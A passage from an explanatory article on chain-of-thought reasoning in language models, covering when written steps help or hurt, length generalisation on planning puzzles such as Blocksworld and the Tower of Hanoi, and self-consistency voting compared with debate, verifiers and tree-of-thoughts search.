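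Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.9% to 27.7%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 34.3% to 53.7%. Vaddi suspects that Haiku kept to the answer format and the other models lost track of it. Either way, the experiment does not show that steps make models worse at legal reasoning.

### What other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In one test story, Sophia moves a green pepper to a blue bottle and leaves the room, and Lily later moves it to a green pantry. Sophia still believes the pepper is in the bottle. Harder questions are about what one person thinks another person thinks, and so on through four levels.

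*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many mental states but needs only one level of belief. Ordinary models did better in every pairing on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which has four levels of belief. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4o by 14 points, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9%, compared with 69.4% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

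Truncated answers may explain part of DeepSeek-R1's poor result. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English text. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where such a limit would cut it off. When the researchers stopped a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. This could be because many of its chains had been reaching the token limit before giving an answer, or because further reasoning had been leading it from right answers to wrong ones.

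Prompting ordinary models to write steps improved their scores on HiToM, from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B. Both models' scores without steps were several points higher in the main comparison, so the true gains may be about half as large. One would still expect gains here, because keeping track of who saw which move is much like following a ball under cups, even if the question is about beliefs.

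### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The large losses on grammars, faces and exceptions were measured on models released in 2024. Two experiments on models from 2026 suggest that losses still occur but are smaller and depend on details of the prompt.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked models to do simple things with letters, such as counting them or deciding whether a word is a palindrome. These tasks are awkward for language models because a single token often covers several letters. The researchers ran two of the models with their reasoning mode on and off. Gemma4-31B did about equally well both ways on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B gave these results for palindromes, in percent:

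| Exemplars in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| One | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| Four | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

The scoring program could read every answer, so formatting errors did not cause the losses. With four exemplars, the model rejected nearly all non-palindromes whether reasoning was on or off, but it recognised 77% of palindromes with reasoning on and 91% with it off. Reasoning helped when the prompt contained no exemplars, so the losses may be due more to the exemplars than to the task.

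*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests commonsense with 100 trick questions. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the choice is whether to walk or sail there. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. Reasoning mode raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.3% to 80.3% and GPT-5.4's from 70.7% to 74.0%. The models could still write out steps with the mode off, so these figures may understate the benefit of doing so.

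Tang also reports that reasoning lowered scores in some categories by 20 points or more and raised them in others by as much as 33. Each category has only five questions, so a model that goes from always solving one question to always failing it loses 20 points in that category. The small overall gains are therefore more reliable than the pattern across categories.

The 2026 experiments by Ariel and colleagues and by Kurtulush also support the main division that Sprague and colleagues found.

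### Three explanations

When steps bring no gain, the lack of a long calculation is a better explanation than missing knowledge. Missing knowledge may explain why steps don't help a model work out whether laptops existed in Aristotle's lifetime. If the model doesn't know when the laptop was invented, writing more text is unlikely to supply the date, and if it does know, the comparison is easy. But steps also do little for reading comprehension, where the text contains most of what the model needs. Missing knowledge also can't explain why steps sometimes make results worse, because the model knows the same things whichever prompt it gets.

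A loss could occur because words cannot express the pattern. Face recognition seems the clearest example, since all the candidates fitted the same description, but Liu and colleagues found similar losses in an easier version where the descriptions could differ. The explanation fits the vehicles even less well. "Look up the licence plate" is easy to put into words, and the loss disappeared when the researchers told the models to do that. The models had been able to reason their way to the right answer, but had chosen a tempting general rule instead. On the artificial grammars, similar guidance removed only a little of the loss, which makes a limit of language more plausible there.

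The third possibility is that the model's first guess is right and its reasoning overturns it. If so, written steps should do the most harm where direct answers are already good, and help where the first guess is tempting but wrong. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) provides evidence for the second prediction. It used puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and found that written steps helped models avoid it. Models trained for conversation also solved most of these puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer, which suggests that their first guesses had already improved.

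To test the first half, researchers need to count how many individual questions change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, because an average can hide both. The palindrome results come fairly close to such a test, since most of the loss was on real palindromes that the model recognised with its reasoning off. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models sometimes discard a correct answer given in the prompt and start thinking again.

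In the pattern-learning experiments, though, the model often kept its unstated first guess even after writing a wrong explanation. The harm came partly from the false rule and partly from the added text between the exemplars and the answer, as the recited sonnets showed.

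## Problems longer or less familiar than the examples

If worked examples teach a model a general procedure, the model should also solve problems longer than those in the prompt. A child who has learned to carry digits can add ten-digit numbers the same way as two-digit ones. GSM8K is a poor test of this because its problems all take two to eight steps, so researchers use puzzles that they can make as long as they like.

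### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test in automated planning. Some blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and the planner must list the moves that turn this arrangement into another. It can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. A program then checks every move.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, gave GPT-4 and two other models of the time a series of prompts that ran from general to narrow. The most general just added "Let's think step by step". The next explained what makes a plan valid and described the state before and after each action, which would suit any planning problem. A third taught a method for every Blocksworld problem: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required stacks. The narrowest of the four taught only how to build a single stack from blocks already on the table.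 (A fifth, narrower still, covered only stacks in alphabetical order.)

The researchers tried the first four prompts on 261 easy problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is one stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. These are the percentages solved:

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
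| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Steps for any planning problem | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Steps for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking examples without steps | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Stacking examples with steps | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 59.3% with the narrowest prompt. Most of that gain came from the reasoning steps, since accuracy reached only 8.8% with stacking examples that left out the steps.

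Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought helps only when the examples are very specific to the problem, but their results support a weaker claim. GPT-4 reached 51.3% with the prompt that gave a method for all Blocksworld problems, and Claude 3 Opus did better with that prompt than with the narrower one. The two prompts that clearly failed contained no method for stacking blocks.

The evidence on length is stronger. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems went up to 20, and accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, whatever the prompt. A stack of 20 takes 38 actions, but they only repeat the steps shown in the examples, picking up the next block and putting it on top. GPT-4 still averaged 59.3% on the 261 problems, so unless most of them were very small, it must often have built stacks taller than any in its examples. It seems to have extended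 the procedure, but unreliably.

Part of the difficulty may have been keeping track of the blocks. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) wrote exemplars that show a search, including its wrong turns, and restate the current position at intervals. They report that this prompt beat the human score of about 78% on a Blocksworld benchmark where GPT-4 had scored about 30%. On the Game of 24, exemplars with mostly random searches scored 70%, compared with 71% for searches guided by human intuition, so the exemplars are unlikely to have worked by teaching a clever strategy.

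### Coins, letters and brackets

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on longer versions of tasks from the first chain-of-thought experiments. With the original 2022 exemplars, its accuracy on the coin-flip task was perfect for one to four people and did not drop below 90% until there were 31. Each step of this task is easy, since the model only has to keep track of whether the coin is heads or tails.

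On the last-letters task, accuracy fell back to the level of direct answers as the list of words grew. The model's answers tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Accuracy also fell when the task changed slightly, from 51% over all lengths for joining the last letters to 27% for joining the last vowels.

Length matters less when the examples break a problem into small enough pieces, as least-to-most prompting did with long SCAN commands.

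A third task was to simplify nested expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Accuracy again fell with length, although the models checked on single operations got all 118 possible ones right. Stechly and colleagues infer that the models had failed to learn the algorithm, and that the decline was not due to small errors adding up. But a model simplifying a long expression also has to find the innermost bracket and copy everything else correctly, and it could make mistakes in those steps that would not show up in a test of single operations.

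### Models trained on one kind of problem

Outsiders don't know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they can't tell how much a problem differs from it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own models, of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, from scratch.

Their artificial problems use two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. The model reads a string and a list of operations, writes the result of each step, and then answers. The researchers varied three things between training and testing:

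- **Task.** Some models trained on three of the four ways to combine two operations, then had to do the fourth. They had practised both operations, yet they got the whole solution right only 0.01% of the time, compared with 100% on familiar combinations.
- **Length.** Models trained on four-letter strings got none of the strings of two, three, five or six letters right. Given five letters, one model answered with four.
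- **Format.** Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced more tokens in the question. Changes to the letters and operations did the most damage, which is unsurprising because they can change the question itself. Changes to the other words mattered less.

One error shows that the models had learned a fixed order of steps. A model that had always replaced the letters and then moved the first one to the end was asked to replace the letters of HUSP twice, which should give HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first replacement, but instead of replacing the letters again, it moved the first one to the end and answered HFCU.

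Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is "a brittle mirage" outside the training data. Their larger models failed in the same ways as their smaller ones. Two ordinary language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, also failed in these ways after further training on these puzzles. After training on two-step problems, both scored 100% on two-step problems, 0% on one-step problems and almost 0% on three-step problems.

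The failure on one-step problems suggests a narrower explanation. The models had carried out the same operations as parts of longer problems, so they didn't lack the ability to solve these easier ones. After training on about three million examples, based on the settings the researchers report, they had apparently learned that a solution always has two steps.

With only two operations and three combinations, a model can also score perfectly in training by memorising three separate rules, and nothing rewards it for learning to combine operations freely. A large language model trains on far more varied material. Variety helped even in these experiments, where models handled new lengths better when their training text came in chunks of different lengths. Adding the missing combination to the training data also fixed the problem quickly, even at about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples.

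The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can write fluent, correct-looking steps without having a general procedure. They are much weaker evidence of when a large model will fail, because no one outside the developers can measure how far a question lies from its training data. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Apple's puzzles

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, which might help them with long problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several of these models on four puzzles.

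- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters in a row have to swap sides. With n of each colour this takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
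- Blocks World is the stacking puzzle again, with a request for the shortest plan.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of increasing difficulty, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. The models without reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on somewhat harder ones, but every model scored close to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size.

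On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, most failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models collapsed, the models also wrote shorter chains, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so the models only had to follow it, they still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

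### Which objections hold

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised three objections.

The most damaging criticism was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had asked models to get six or more pairs across the river in a boat that holds three people, which is impossible, and had marked the models wrong for failing. They have since dropped those cases, but they point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

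Lawsen also argued that the models hit their token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit, and the Apple team has removed everything above 12 disks. But eight disks take 255 moves, or only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early on their own. This explanation doesn't fit the errors very well, because the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40.

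In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had surely seen. Even so, the result is good evidence that they knew the algorithm, although they had trouble carrying it out move by move. That would also explain why spelling it out in the prompt didn't help.

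Errors that add up over many moves can make accuracy seem to collapse suddenly. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi about 28% of the time, an eight-disk one 8% of the time, and a ten-disk one almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, which rules out a memorised solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves roughly as it would if small random errors were accumulating.

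The Apple team replies that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, but a model's most likely next move can also be wrong. A better objection is that the error rate seems to rise with the number of disks. An error rate of one in 40 moves would spoil about half of all five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles.

Failures on River Crossing need a different explanation, because an 11-move solution leaves little room for errors to build up. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, which the Apple team used for three pairs, so the failure on those puzzles was specific to certain models. It also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The solution takes almost 200 crossings but is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that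 the hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work and the model has to search for one.

### Planning with newer models

The strongest models can now solve planning problems far larger than those that defeated GPT-4. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools. To see how much they relied on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. These are the numbers of problems solved:

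| Model or program | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

The two worked examples in each prompt came from other domains, so the models could not have learned from them how to stack blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems, five more than the planning program. In its written reasoning, it often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, which is the method Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach in 2024.

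Gemini's lead varied by domain. It solved all 45 problems in a domain with repetitive plans, but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where the program solved 31. It also sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names. That can't explain most of its success, because it solved only seven fewer problems in the four domains it never recognised than it had before the names were randomised.

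In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues looked for the plan length at which Gemini 3 Pro fails. The prompt contained one solved Blocksworld problem, with four blocks and a six-step plan. In the main series of 33 problems, the number of towers, their height and the number of blocks to retrieve increased together. The model solved the first 15, which needed up to 422 steps, with the shortest possible plans. After that it solved only one more, with 536 steps.

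The model's chains of thought grew steadily, by about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, which suggests that it was working through the moves one by one. Past its limit, it usually failed outright instead of finding a plan longer than the shortest one. In another series, it gave a 16-step plan for a problem that needed 1,614 steps.

Whether the model solved a problem also depended on how the problem was presented, not only on how many steps it took. When the researchers rewrote the same 33 problems as abstract graphs, the model failed some of the easy ones but solved six of the 15 longest, all of which it had failed as Blocksworld problems. The longest of these took 1,284 steps.

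Bohnet and colleagues report that the model outperformed conventional planners, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment. Bohnet and colleagues' main series of problems also suits the model's approach. Each tower holds at most one block that the goal needs, so the model can deal with the towers one at a time. When each tower held two such blocks, the model solved 18 of 50 problems, and most of its plans were longer than necessary.

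### Where accuracy still falls

GPT-4 had trouble with short stacks, and some smaller open models still do, but the failure is limited to particular models. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tested four of these smaller models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They solved between 0% and 40% of a set of Blocksworld problems, and none solved any delivery-planning problems.

Every generation of models so far has lost accuracy as problems get longer, but the loss now starts at much longer problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) raised the difficulty of nine kinds of puzzle level by level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between levels one and three on puzzles with many constraints or planning steps. GPT-5 Pro was reliable up to level five or six on most puzzles, then failed too. The models reached the highest levels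 on puzzles that repeat one simple pattern, such as the Tower of Hanoi.

Models can reach the limit much sooner on unfamiliar problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on an artificial task with adjustable depth. Without tools, Sol 5.6 solved ten out of ten problems at depth 15, and Opus 4.8 solved six out of ten. At depth 127, each solved three out of 100. Letting them use a tool for the calculation prevented most of this collapse.

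## Sampling many chains and taking a vote

When a model makes a mistake in a chain of thought, it may not make the same mistake on another try. Self-consistency takes advantage of this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, set out the procedure:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt and sample k chains at a temperature above zero, so that they differ.
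2. Read the final answer off each chain and ignore the steps.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In one of the paper's examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Asked for the distance between the stops, PaLM 540B's greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45. The method assumes that correct chains end at the same answer, while wrong ones are less likely to agree with each other.

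### The original results

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared a vote among 40 chains with a single greedy chain. These are the accuracies for PaLM 540B, in percent:

| Benchmark | One greedy chain | Vote among 40 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | +17.9 |
| AQuA | 35.8 | 48.3 | +12.5 |
| SVAMP | 79.0 | 86.6 | +7.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.3 | 81.6 | +6.3 |
| MultiArith | 94.7 | 99.3 | +4.6 |
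| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.7 | +3.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0 | 80.7 | +1.7 |

Voting raised the score of the much weaker UL2 20B only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. The model scored 0% with and without voting on a task that required joining the last letters of four words, because a vote cannot help if no chain is right.

Voting also raised accuracy on some tasks where a single chain of reasoning had lowered it. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with direct answers, 79.1% with one chain and 86.3% with the vote. But this compares 40 chains with one direct answer, and voting among 40 direct answers might also have raised accuracy.

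Forty chains cost about 40 times as much as one. The researchers suggest starting with five or ten, which give most of the gain.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of chains k, the vote is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

With p = 0.6, a majority vote of five chains is right about 68% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (34.6%), exactly four are (25.9%) and all five are (7.8%). With 41 chains, this rises to about 90%. If p = 0.4, a vote of five is right only about 32% of the time, and a vote of 41 about 10%.

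More chains therefore make the vote's outcome more predictable, whether it is right or wrong. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues use this to explain why benchmark accuracy rises and then levels off. Suppose a model's chains are right 70% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 20% of the time on the other three. A single chain scores 55% on average. A large vote almost always gets the seven right and the three wrong, so it scores close to 70%, and more chains cannot raise it further.

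When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose each of five chains is right 40% of the time. If all wrong chains give the same answer, the right answer needs three votes and wins about 32% of the time. If no two wrong chains agree, the right answer needs only two votes and wins at least 66% of the time.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give the exact threshold. Let c be the share of wrong chains that give the most common wrong answer. The right answer is the most likely one, and so wins a large enough vote, if

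$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If all wrong chains agree, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. On a four-option question with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, c is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%.

Correlated errors limit what extra chains can add. The sampling itself is independent, but a question that misleads one chain is likely to mislead others. Nguyen and colleagues assume that every pair of chains has the same correlation, ρ, and calculate that k chains are worth

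$$\frac{k}{1+\rho(k-1)}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 40 chains are worth about 4.5 independent ones, and no number of chains is worth more than five.

### A right answer among the samples

A vote can fail even when some chains are right. If each chain is right 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 is right is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A perfect checker would find the right answer among them, but a vote would nearly always return a more common wrong answer. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one chain is right, which is also the score a perfect checker would achieve.

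Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the gap between coverage and selection by sampling up to 10,000 solutions per problem. On 128 MATH problems, Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When they selected answers by voting or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

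Some of that coverage must come from luck, because a model that guesses 10,000 times will hit many short numerical answers. The tiny Pythia-160M got 0.27% of MATH problems right on one attempt but reached 57% coverage. But luck is not the main explanation on GSM8K, where Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama 3 8B's chains with answers marked correct and found sound steps in more than 90%, even on problems the model rarely solved.

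When a program can check each attempt, one correct attempt is enough to solve a problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, using the projects' own tests as the checker. For 11.3% of the issues, however, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same solution.

For most other questions, the choice is between voting and an imperfect verifier, such as the one that Cobbe and colleagues trained. A cheaper option than training one is to show the model its own solutions and ask which is best. Mirzaei tested this on Qwen2.5 models by drawing eight solutions per question and comparing the model's choice with a simple count of the same eight:

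| Model size and benchmark | Model chooses | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The vote did better every time, though at 7 billion parameters the difference could be due to chance. The smallest model chose the first solution about three-quarters of the time, so its poor results came partly from a bias towards that position.

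Larger models of that period also judged their own work poorly. When Wang, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its GSM8K answers were correct, it accepted 99.2% of the correct answers but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones. On MATH, it rejected 46.1% of the wrong answers.

Newer models may use their samples better by reading them all and then writing a new answer. *Learning to Refine* (2025) tested this on competition mathematics and found that models with at least 14 billion parameters tended to gain more than smaller ones.

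### Elaborate methods at the same cost

If a vote among plain chains gains this much, a more elaborate method has to beat the vote to justify its extra computation. Wang, Jain and colleagues compared six such methods with voting on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models. They used 100 questions from each benchmark and allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question.

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer, read each other's answers and revise their own. On most benchmarks, a debate with six copies and three rounds, which took 18 calls, did worse than a vote. The first round is the same as six independent chains, so any difference comes from the later rounds. The answers became less varied in those rounds, which suggests that the copies were adopting each other's mistakes.

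In Reflexion, the model judges its own answer, writes down what went wrong and tries again. Reflexion did worse than both debate and voting. It did better than voting when the researchers told the model which answers were correct, so the weak point was the model's judgement of its own answers.

The other strategies mostly fell short too. On HotpotQA, however, voting among plan-and-solve chains beat voting among ordinary ones, so a better prompt can still help when voting is used.

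The clear exception was tree of thoughts on the Game of 24. With GPT-4, it solved 74% of the puzzles, while a vote among 100 chains solved 17%. At least one of the 100 chains was right on 56% of the puzzles, and a short program could have identified it, so much of the vote's poor result came from failing to select a correct chain.

The 2024 study used only 100 questions per benchmark and gave no error estimates, so it could not establish small differences. Mirzaei's 2026 experiment used 150 questions per benchmark and reported confidence intervals. It found that no method reliably beat voting when both used the same number of tokens. In ten of its 36 comparisons, the other method was reliably worse than voting, and all ten involved a model choosing among or revising its own answers. The experiment could usually detect only differences of at least five or six points, so smaller benefits remain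 possible.

Research on debate has reached similar results:

- Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, attribute most of debate's gains to the vote at the end, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026). That paper's own experiments gave debate only a slight advantage over voting on average.
- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that a debate among small models beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU. Against a vote among nine independent answers, the advantage disappeared.
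- Nguyen and colleagues gave models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a fixed number of tokens for reading and writing combined. Voting was significantly better than debate in 57% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap nearly vanished when the models had plenty of tokens.
- *PACE* (2026) cites a test by Ferreira and colleagues on 23 models from eleven vendor families. Debate often tied with voting or did worse when both could generate the same amount of text.

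Some recent results favour other methods over voting. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that repeatedly refining an answer beat voting among parallel chains for GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, given the same compute. These models are more capable than the ones Mirzaei tested and may be better at correcting themselves. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) argues for multi-agent methods, but measures compute as time per task instead of tokens. The case for voting at equal compute is therefore strongest for small models and older ones such as GPT-3.5.

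### Where voting fails

To count votes, a program must be able to tell which answers match. Two good summaries of a report will rarely use the same words, so each would get one vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to tasks like summarization if there were a good way to tell whether two answers agree.

A vote also can't correct a mistake that most chains share, such as a misreading of the question. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 chains for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama 3 8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet compared with a single chain, it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because the gains were larger than the losses. These percentages count every drop, however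 small, so they make voting look worse than it is for someone who cares about the total score.

High agreement among the chains is a poor sign of correctness on questions this hard. On the questions where the chains agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. In 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that agreement closely tracked accuracy on GSM8K, a much easier benchmark.

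Giving more weight to confident chains does not solve the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark and found no significant improvement over a plain vote in any of them. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Voting adds little on questions that a model already answers reliably. In Mirzaei's experiment, sampling 16 chains raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 90.1% to 93.4% and its average token count from 285 to 4,560. Sixteen chains added 10.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 70.1%.

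Althoubi found both limits when he ran two sizes of Qwen3 model with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, which makes the remaining errors harder to outvote. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But the models also made fewer errors. Averaged over both sizes and five benchmarks, the share of questions on which fewer than half the chains were right fell from 37% to 14%.

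### Stopping early

Sampling a fixed number of chains wastes tokens on easy questions, where the first few already agree. The safest way to save tokens is to stop when the remaining chains can no longer change the winner, as in *EMS* (2026). This gives the same answer as the full vote, but if the full vote uses 40 chains, it still needs at least 21.

Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, accepts a small risk of stopping too soon. After each chain, it considers only the two most common answers, with v₁ and v₂ votes. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains, it starts by treating every possible split between them as equally likely, then calculates the probability that the leader would keep its majority if sampling went on forever:

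$$P(\theta > 0.5), \quad \theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(v_1+1,\; v_2+1)$$

Sampling stops when this probability passes a chosen threshold. At a 95% threshold, four chains that all agree are enough, since the probability is then 96.9%. If one chain disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes.

Early-stopping self-consistency uses a simpler test, described in *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026). It stops sampling when the most recent answers, such as the last five, are all the same. The method in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* can stop after one written chain and one program if they give the same answer.

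The savings depend on how hard the questions are. Bahuguna drew eight chains, stopped if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted among 64. On GPQA Diamond, this used 63% as many samples as the full vote for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the full vote.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) generate one greedy chain and then use a rule to decide whether to take a vote. On small models, the rule skipped 45–99% of the votes and used 36–79% less computation than always voting among five chains. They also calculated that a perfect rule, one that voted only when a vote would help, would use only 23–30% of the computation and be more accurate than always voting in all 12 cases they tested.

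## Tree of thoughts: searching over partial solutions

A vote compares finished chains, but a chain may have gone wrong at its first step. When GPT-4 played the Game of 24 with chain-of-thought prompting, about 60% of its chains had failed after one operation, but the model still wrote out the remaining operations. These chains usually failed because the three numbers left could no longer make 24.

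Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had a language model judge partial solutions so that a system could drop hopeless ones early and use its tokens on the others. Each partial solution can branch into several longer ones, forming a tree. An ordinary computer program keeps track of the tree. It calls the model to suggest next steps and, in separate calls, to judge them.

Long proposed much the same method at about the same time in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (2023) and tried it on Sudoku. GPT-3.5 filled in the board, and a program checked each partly filled board against the rules. If a board broke a rule, or if the search had already tried more than five continuations of it, the program returned to the previous board. Long's checker applied the rules of Sudoku exactly, whereas Yao and colleagues relied on a language model to evaluate partial solutions,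 and its evaluations could be wrong.

### Four design choices

Tree of thoughts is a general recipe, and anyone who uses it has to make four choices.

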